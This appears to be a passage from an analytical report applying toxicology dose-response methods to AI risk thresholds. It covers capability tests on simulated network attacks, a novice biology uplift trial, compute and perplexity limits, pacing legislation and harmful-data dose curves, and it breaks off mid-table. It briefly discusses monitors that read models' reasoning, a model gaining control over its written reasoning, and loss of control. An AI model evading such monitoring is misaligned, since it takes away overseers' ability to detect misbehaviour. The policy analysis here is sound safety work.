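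The Committee on Toxicity nevertheless recommends using the benchmark dose alongside the NOAEL. Many existing studies have too few doses to support a reliable curve, and sometimes only the highest dose has an effect. Different software can give different answers from the same data, and some members worried that assessors would accept those answers without understanding the calculation. These members also pointed out that toxicologists have long known the NOAEL's limitations and have designed their methods to account for them.

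Hardy and colleagues consider the benchmark dose better in every case. But the committee has a point about sparse data, because a curve fitted to one or two informative doses depends mostly on the choice of model, as the limits for chlordane did. The benchmark dose works best when the study includes several doses near the level of interest.

### Capability as a dose

The parts of this method have rough counterparts in tests of AI models.

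| Toxicology | Capability testing |
|---|---|
| Dose | How capable a model is |
| Group of animals | Repeated trials of a model, or people who use it |
| Control group | People without the model |
| Adverse effect | A completed practice attack, or another stand-in for harm |
| NOAEL | The most capable model in which testers found no dangerous ability |
| LOAEL | The least capable model in which they found one |
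| Benchmark dose | The capability at which success rises by a small, chosen amount |
| Safety factor | A margin between the last clean result and the level that calls for safeguards |

The analogy needs care with the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network, where GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and earlier models never did. These are the same numbers as for the animals at 100 milligrams, so a strict significance test would find no effect. That would make GPT-5.5 the NOAEL and Mythos Preview, with six completions, the LOAEL. This is clearly wrong, because GPT-5.5 could not have completed the attack by luck. Toxicologists need a control group because animals also fall ill for other reasons, and trials with people need one just as much because some people succeed without a model.

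Toxicologists can give animals more of the same substance, and they generally assume that a higher dose has at least as much effect as a lower one. AI models can't be ranked on a single scale like dose, because two models may differ in their training data, design and particular skills. Applying the same assumption to AI would mean that the better model overall is at least as good at every dangerous task, which may not be true.

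Dividing by a safety factor is even harder to apply to AI models. Cutting a dose from 40 milligrams to 20 halves the exposure, but a model that scores 20 percent on a test isn't half as dangerous as one that scores 40 percent. A developer also can't release a hundredth of a model's ability, though it can restrict who uses the model.

One rule that carries over well to AI is to take the lowest NOAEL across all harmful effects. A chemical that is safe for the liver can still fail because of its effect on the kidneys. Similarly, a model that shows no ability to help with biological weapons is not a clean reference for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach that starts from intolerable outcomes and tests whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one. This is closer to how toxicologists work, since they start with the harm they want to prevent.

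### Models shown not to be dangerous

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered using this kind of reasoning to decide which models to regulate. They suggested that regulators could take as a reference point the most capable models shown not to have dangerous capabilities, and apply the rules only to models they expected to be more capable. The reference models serve as the NOAEL, though the paper doesn't use the term.

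The proposal has a practical advantage over a fixed number because regulators can raise the line when a more capable model turns out to be harmless, and so spend less time on models that pose no danger. But Anderljung and colleagues had serious doubts about it and did not recommend it outright. A developer might train a new model with less compute and data than the reference model, but with a better algorithm or dataset. To decide whether the new model was likely to be safer, regulators would need information that companies keep secret and that is hard to interpret.

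The reference's reliability also depends on the tests behind it. If testers later find ways to elicit stronger capabilities from an old model, every exemption based on that model is in doubt. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so any model available then might have served as a reference. OpenAI's Critical ratings mean that a safe reference for cyberattacks would now have to be a model well behind the frontier.

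METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers with less capable models, applies similar reasoning. A developer may rely on low-cost tests while its models are substantially behind the most capable models or any hazardous ones. The mention of hazardous models matters because being behind the frontier is reassuring only if the models in between are safe. OpenAI's rule on monitoring models at least as capable as Sol uses a reference model in the opposite way. OpenAI rated Sol as High in cyber, so Sol is more like a LOAEL.

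### Intervals and buffers in effective compute

A clean result applies most directly to the model tested, but developers also need to know how long they can rely on it as their models improve. Anthropic's earlier policy partly addressed this using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic routinely checked whether a model was notably more capable than its predecessors. One sign was an improvement on risk-relevant benchmarks equivalent to four times the effective compute, which triggered a full assessment.

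An interval of this kind determines when to test again, not how far a model must be from danger, so it is not a safety factor on its own. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 100 units of effective compute, and a model at 90 units passes every test. If the next assessment comes after a fourfold increase, the developer might not test again until 360 units, well past the point where the ability appears. To prevent this, the tests would have to raise an alarm at 25 units, so that a fourfold increase from any clean result would not go past 100. A buffer at least as large as the interval would therefore work like a safety factor.

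Even then, it would be less dependable than the factor used for chemicals. Nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous ability requires, and better prompts or tools can make a model more capable without any further training. Toxicologists can at least publish the steps from a study to a limit. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and quoted the company as saying it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

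Anthropic also had a rule that it would treat a model as above a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule didn't depend on a multiple of compute. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under stricter protections called ASL-3. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Developers now rely more on this kind of judgement, and on written arguments that a model is safe, than on a fixed margin.

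### What zero successes prove

Suppose a model fails in every one of n independent attempts at an attack. Its true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The exact method that Anterola and colleagues applied to GPT-5.5 gives the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The upper bound is about 31 percent with no successes in 10 attempts and about 3.6 percent with none in 100. A developer would need 368 attempts without a success to bring the bound below 1 percent.

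How reassuring 100 clean trials are depends on how many people will attempt an attack. If 10,000 people used the model to attack hospitals, a success rate of 3.6 percent would mean 360 successful attacks. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 100 trials are too few to establish that.

A rule based on the upper bound would treat small tests much as the BMDL does. If a developer had to apply stronger safeguards unless the bound was below 5 percent, it could avoid them only by running at least 72 attempts, all of which failed. A developer with a safe model would then have a reason to test it more.

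Counting only complete successes also discards much of the evidence. On the simulated network, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 each failed to complete the attack in ten attempts, so the upper bound on the success rate is 31 percent for both. But Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through on average, while GPT-4o barely started. That difference is much more useful than the two success counts for predicting whether the next model would succeed.

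### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The same problem arises when people use the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a laboratory tool carrying a fluorescent protein. All participants could search the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

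The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with model access did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no statistically significant effect, and a toxicology study would classify a dose with this result as a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

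But the interval includes effects larger than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but the tasks turned out much harder than expected. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could not have settled whether the models crossed the factor-of-two threshold that Anterola and colleagues suggest for biology.

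The answer also depends on whether one measures uplift as a ratio or a difference. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. The trial is therefore evidence against a rise of 10 points, but it does not rule out a 2.5-fold rise. When few people succeed without help, even a large relative increase adds only a few points.

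Hong and colleagues learned more by looking beyond the final result, as toxicologists do with the benchmark dose. They combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some improvement at 85.5 percent. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without models, and they finished about six days earlier on average. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

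The participants' records show that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, which may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship between access to a model and success. This result may also mean that the novices did not know how to use the models well, in which case more skilled users would gain more.

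The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices working alone a very large improvement on a typical task. The results don't show that these models were harmless. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks without combining them into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case for frontier models.

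The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Toxicologists extrapolate from high doses to low ones, but here one would have to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might remove one of the novices' main obstacles without making them any better with the equipment. Only another, larger trial could measure the combined effect. With a starting success rate of 6.6 percent, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. They would also need to work quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released more capable models.

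## Thresholds on training compute, perplexity and the pace of AI research

A laboratory trial takes months and tests for one kind of harm. Other thresholds are based on general progress: how much computation goes into training a model, how well the model predicts text, or how fast AI research is moving. Developers can track these quantities from one model to the next, and a sudden change may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But none of these quantities measures harm, so whoever sets a threshold has to guess how dangerous models beyond it will be.

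### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

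US Executive Order 14110 used a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶. For models above it, companies had to report to the government their planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. California and New York also use 10²⁶, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to Anthropic.

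| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Notification, reports on security and testing |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | For large developers, a published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | For large developers, published capability thresholds and how they apply them |

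None of these rules forbids developers from training a model above the threshold. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### Counting compute before training

A developer can estimate training compute from a model's design and the amount of training data. For language models, a common approximation is:

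C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

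The developer needs this figure anyway to plan the run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about 16 weeks to train this model. A company renting out the chips could check the total number of operations without seeing the training data or the model's design.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful, but cutting the training compute makes the model worse if the design and algorithm stay the same.

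People disagree about which operations to count. A recital in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and outside developers would have to recount the compute for every version they made. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Their argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now get much more of a model's ability from the later stages of training.

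### Why compute is only a first filter

More training compute usually reduces a model's prediction error, which usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model usually poses more risk. Each relationship is imperfect. The risk from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

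Better algorithms weaken the first relationship. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be matched about three years and four months from now by one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Reasoning at run time weakens the second relationship, because users can get more from a model without more training. Larger token budgets had this effect on the simulated corporate network.

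Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should decide which models regulators and developers examine, while capability tests should decide most of the safeguards. A crude threshold is acceptable if crossing it leads only to a notification and some tests. A regulator might also require precautions straight away, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this approach to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is high enough to justify a fuller study.

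A training compute threshold works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, since the result is just an unnecessary evaluation. But it misses small models that turn out to be dangerous, because nobody is required to evaluate them. Heim and Koessler would leave part of that problem to other regulations and would consider adding a second measure, such as the number of users. A specialised model for biological design could fall below both thresholds.

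### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Hot Air estimates that today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

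Falling prices support Sacks's objection. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, and computing power per dollar had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that trend continued, the same run would now cost about half as much, so more small companies could afford to cross the threshold.

Better algorithms, by contrast, let developers build a more capable model each year with the same 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator worried about a particular ability would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models that have it. A regulator worried mainly about models more capable than any tested before would raise the threshold as the frontier advanced, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

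Anthropic's draft had a second threshold. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened harm on the scale that California and New York call catastrophic. The draft thus used compute to determine which models the law covered, and risk to determine which of them the government could block. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar two-stage approach, but their second stage uses capability instead of harm.

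Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

### How perplexity works

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure closer to what a model has learned. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Developers then test it on held-out text, which was not in the training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

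Log-perplexity is the average penalty for these predictions:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(i)

Here n is the number of tokens, p(i) is the probability the model gave the correct token at position i, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would score 0.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, L, is about 0.80. If a better model raised the second probability to 0.5 and left the others unchanged, L would fall to 0.63. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.2 for the first model, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

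Pachocki published approximate scores for several stages of OpenAI's progress. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of L means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is e^(−L).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
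| Below 0.8 | Above 45 percent | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47 percent | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 percent | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. If two models with log-perplexities of 0.91 and 0.99 each perform at their average on a 100-token passage, the first assigns it about 3,000 times (e⁸) the probability that the second does.

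### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit and the milestone for crossing it. He also wants them to agree how to evaluate models that fall between the two limits, and how to test the arguments that those models are safe, before anyone uses one.

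This is an if-then commitment, but its trigger differs from those in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangers, so a model with an unforeseen dangerous ability might not cross any of them. A limit on perplexity would apply whatever the new ability was.

Pachocki favors acting now because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He thinks a similarly sudden advance in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough for them to keep up.

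The mathematical results are some evidence that a small improvement in perplexity can bring a large change in ability. However, they come from a single company's models, which may also have differed in other ways. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point. A limit at 0.70 might therefore be a sensible precaution, but it would not be based on any measurement of danger.

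### Comparing scores between companies

Pachocki admits that developers use different training data and test on different datasets. His own figures, chosen because OpenAI relies on them most, measure how well its models predict code in its internal codebase, which outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. He also notes the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the published curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

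The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and its model averages 0.80 per token, for a total penalty of 800. A second company's tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens. If its model predicts the whole file equally well, the total penalty is still 800, but the average is 0.89. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the two models are equally good. Companies could fix this by dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to agree on the text.

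Mowshowitz would begin by comparing successive models from the same company, where these differences matter less. Even this comparison requires care, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for the change. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

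### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity doesn't measure improvements made outside pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable, as Pachocki acknowledges, but doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz finds little difference between the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

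He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4.5 would therefore probably have allowed GPT-5.5, one of the first two models to complete the simulated 32-step network attack. Perplexity could not have replaced a direct test of cyberattack capability. A binding limit might make this problem worse by encouraging developers to stop pretraining just short of it and spend the compute on reinforcement learning instead.

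Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Some tokens are unpredictable however good the model is, such as a name that a programmer picked at random. A model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

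Some people outside OpenAI still support the idea. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because AI seems to be speeding up research largely by making training more efficient. A compute threshold misses these gains, but perplexity captures those that improve pretraining. Mowshowitz wants other companies to publish their scores too. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but he complains that it has not named a concrete alternative.

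### OpenAI's follow-up

In a follow-up published by OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

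Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning shows why this is urgent.

Their first principle is hard to express in perplexity. A score of 0.70 describes how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, and Pachocki himself says this doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't show how much better the model is than a person at persuading voters or designing a virus. OpenAI would need other tests to measure that, and would then have to decide how large a lead to allow.

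Pachocki does not set a first limit, and neither do Altman and Brockman. Pachocki forecasts that new abilities may appear in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but no company has promised to stop there. OpenAI also has not said what score a model would need on a monitorability test before a developer could proceed.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that relies on thresholds but doesn't set them (Amodei, 2026). The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". The last two are the closest to thresholds on general progress.

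The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. It would apply to frontier models with greatly improved capabilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, a developer could not use such a model to improve the next generation. Hot Air expects narrow exceptions for work on safety and security.

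A fixed wait would have more effect as AI research sped up. A 90-day wait might hardly matter if developers needed a year to build each new model, but it would become the main constraint if AI cut that time to a month. If each model helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would not limit how much better each generation was. Developers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so research would slow down without stopping.

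The rule still needs a threshold for how much a model must improve before the wait applies. If only large improvements counted, a developer could avoid the wait by releasing several small ones in succession, unless the agency measured improvement from the last model that triggered the wait.

Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a threshold without meeting the requirements. Hot Air reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Both approaches therefore depend on measuring capability, and the agency would face the same problems as the companies when it wrote its definitions and tests.

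Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. The legal wait would be roughly four to six times as long. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Unlike the 14-day wait, this delay depends on how well prepared Anthropic is, and Mynavi News reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security improvements are insufficient by then.

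Critics disagree about whether the plan is too strict or too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would also need a threshold so that an agency could identify these systems, preferably before they were built. Hot Air objects that the rules would bind only American companies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles on risk assessment and testing but doubts that they would do much to constrain a company determined to get around them.

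### Measuring the pace of AI research

Faster AI research can increase many dangers at once, including loss of control and the concentration of power. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't try to calculate its expected harm, as they do for cyberattacks. They propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure AI progress.
2. Establish the normal rate of progress.
3. Determine whether a new model breaks the trend.

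Suppose an index of general ability has been rising by 10 points a year, and new models usually land within 2 points of the trend. A model that lands 8 points above the trend suggests that something has changed. Anterola and colleagues argue that a threshold based on such departures from the trend covers the language all three major companies already use for automated AI research.

The main weakness is delay. If progress doubled to 20 points a year, models would be less than 2 points above the old trend after two months. The change would begin to stand out from the usual variation only after three months, when models would be 2.5 points above the old trend and developers would have made six months' worth of normal progress. Waiting longer to be sure that the doubling will last adds to the delay, while acting on the first unusual model would cause more false alarms.

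The result could also depend on the choice of measure. Measured by perplexity, OpenAI made little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the improvement that began with GPT-5.3 looks like a sharp break. An index that included reasoning would show substantial progress throughout that period and perhaps a smaller break at the end. Developers and regulators would have to agree on the measure and the baseline years before testing a new model, for the same reason that testers should fix the number of trials in advance.

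### A doubling attributable to AI

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress also requires that automation plausibly be the main reason for the doubling. Developers already use AI, so nobody can observe how fast research would go without it. Anthropic has to estimate that rate from older trends or from judgements about how long the work would otherwise take.

The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. If researchers spend half of a project writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, AI that made the coding ten times as fast would cut the project to 55 percent of its original length, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instantaneous coding would only double the pace. AI would have to shorten the experiments or choose better ones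 to speed up the project further.

Doubling the pace is even harder when part of the progress comes from buying more chips. In the earlier example, doubling the pace turned a normal year's ninefold gain into an 81-fold one. Suppose the ninefold gain combines a fourfold increase in compute, the trend Heim and Koessler report, with a 2.25-fold improvement in algorithms. If compute still grew only fourfold, the remaining 20.25-fold gain would have to come from better algorithms. Algorithms would have to improve about 3.7 times as fast as normal (ln 20.25 / ln 2.25).

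Pachocki describes a steep acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining scores in 2026, but attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. A test based only on a break in the trend could count this as crossing the threshold. Under Anthropic's criterion it probably would not count, because AI was not the main cause. Considering the cause is useful for judging whether AI research is becoming automated, but less useful for judging whether safety work can keep up, since faster progress leaves less time for it whatever the cause.

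In November 2026, Anthropic found that it had met this threshold, but it based the finding partly on what it expected from future models, so the finding does not establish that a doubling had already occurred. Anthropic also judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a company's pace of research depends on more than one model.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a slower pace. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a stronger commitment, in which a developer works out how fast it can safely advance with its current procedures and promises not to go faster. Under the proposal, a developer could exceed that pace if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

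## How harmful output rises with the share of harmful pretraining data

Neither compute nor perplexity measures what a model's training data was about. A limit on harmful data would address this, but to set one, a developer would need to know how a model's output changes as the share of harmful data rises. Researchers can test this directly by training the same model several times on datasets that differ only in that share, but they have rarely done so because training is expensive. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on a text-to-image model in *No Safe Dose*.

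### One image model, seven datasets

The researchers began with 7.94 million synthetic images with captions, taken from public collections. An automatic classifier, LlavaGuard, labeled 96,000 of them (1.2 percent) unsafe, using nine categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers made seven datasets by removing the unsafe images, duplicating them or drawing smaller samples. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using the same design and number of training steps.

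Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe content. LlavaGuard classified the images, and three other classifiers did the same as a check.

| Images in the dataset | Unsafe images | Unsafe share (percent) | Unsafe output (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
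| 8.24 million | 412,000, with duplicates | 5 | 25.5 |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with duplicates | 9.6 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6 | 26.2 |

Across the four largest datasets, unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe training images, but by less and less. Raising the share from 0 to 1.2 percent adds 4 percentage points of unsafe output, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 percent adds less than one. The measured level depends on the classifier, ranging from 9.2 to 19.3 percent for the model trained on no unsafe images. With every classifier, though, unsafe output increases as the share goes from 0 to 1.2 to 5 percent.

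Friedrich and colleagues call the increase from 1.2 percent unsafe data to 20.6 percent unsafe output a 17-fold amplification. That comparison is misleading because nine out of ten prompts asked for something unsafe, and most of the unsafe output would have appeared anyway.

### Share, count and exposure

A rule could limit either the share of unsafe images or their number. A limit of 100,000 images would be very strict for a dataset of ten billion and hardly a limit for a dataset of one million.

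In the table, the share of unsafe images in a dataset predicts harmful output much better than their number does. Models trained on 7.94 million and 1 million images, with the same 1.2 percent share of unsafe images, have harmful output rates of 20.6 and 21.5 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the same 96,000 unsafe images make up 9.6 percent of a smaller dataset instead of 1.2 percent of a larger one, the rate rises from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. The dataset of 100,000 images is an exception, perhaps because it has too little variety to train a good model.

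One complication is that a higher share of unsafe images also meant more exposure to them during training and more repetition of each one. Every model saw 25.6 million images in total, repeating its dataset as needed. At a share of 1.2 percent, about 310,000 of those views were of unsafe images, whatever the size of the dataset. At 9.6 percent, about 2.5 million were, and the model saw each of the 96,000 unsafe images about 26 times instead of three.

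To separate the effects of share and exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with a 0.6 percent share of harmful data for twice as long. During the second half of training, its exposure doubled but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. This is good evidence that more exposure doesn't keep raising the rate of unsafe output when the share stays the same.

The evidence that share matters when models have seen the same number of unsafe images is weaker. By the end of its longer training, the 0.6 percent model had seen about as many unsafe images as the 1.2 percent model had after the usual number of steps. Their rates of harmful output were 18.8 and 20.0 percent on a sample of 4,000 prompts, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Also, only one model had a 0.6 percent share.

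A limit on the share of harmful data is convenient for developers because it can stay the same as the dataset grows. But the experiment only covers growth from 1 million to 8 million images, and web-scraped datasets can contain billions.

### The fitted curve

Friedrich and colleagues summarise their results with a curve that levels off:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the unsafe share of the training data and q is the unsafe share of the output, both in percent. When p is zero, q is 16.6 percent. Unsafe data can add at most 10.6 points, which limits q to about 27 percent. Half of that increase occurs by the time p reaches 1.2 percent, the unsafe share in the original data. The exponent, 1.16, determines how steeply the curve rises.

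At a 1.2 percent share of harmful data, the curve predicts 21.9 percent harmful output, but the model trained on the full dataset produced 20.6 percent. The curve is too high there because the fit also includes the two smaller datasets with the same share, which led to more harmful output. The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation across the seven datasets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the datasets have only four different shares. None of those shares lies between 0 and 1.2 percent, where the curve rises fastest and where a developer would most likely want to set a limit.

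### A benchmark dose for unsafe images

The results are detailed enough to estimate a benchmark dose, in this case a share of unsafe images. Suppose a developer is willing to accept a rise of two percentage points over the rate at zero. On a straight line between the results at 0 and 1.21 percent (the unrounded share), this rise comes at

1.21 × 2 / (20.6 − 16.6) ≈ 0.6 percent

In the original dataset, that would be about 48,000 unsafe images. Other reasonable calculations from the same experiment give different answers.

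| Calculation | Share at which output rises by two points |
|---|---|
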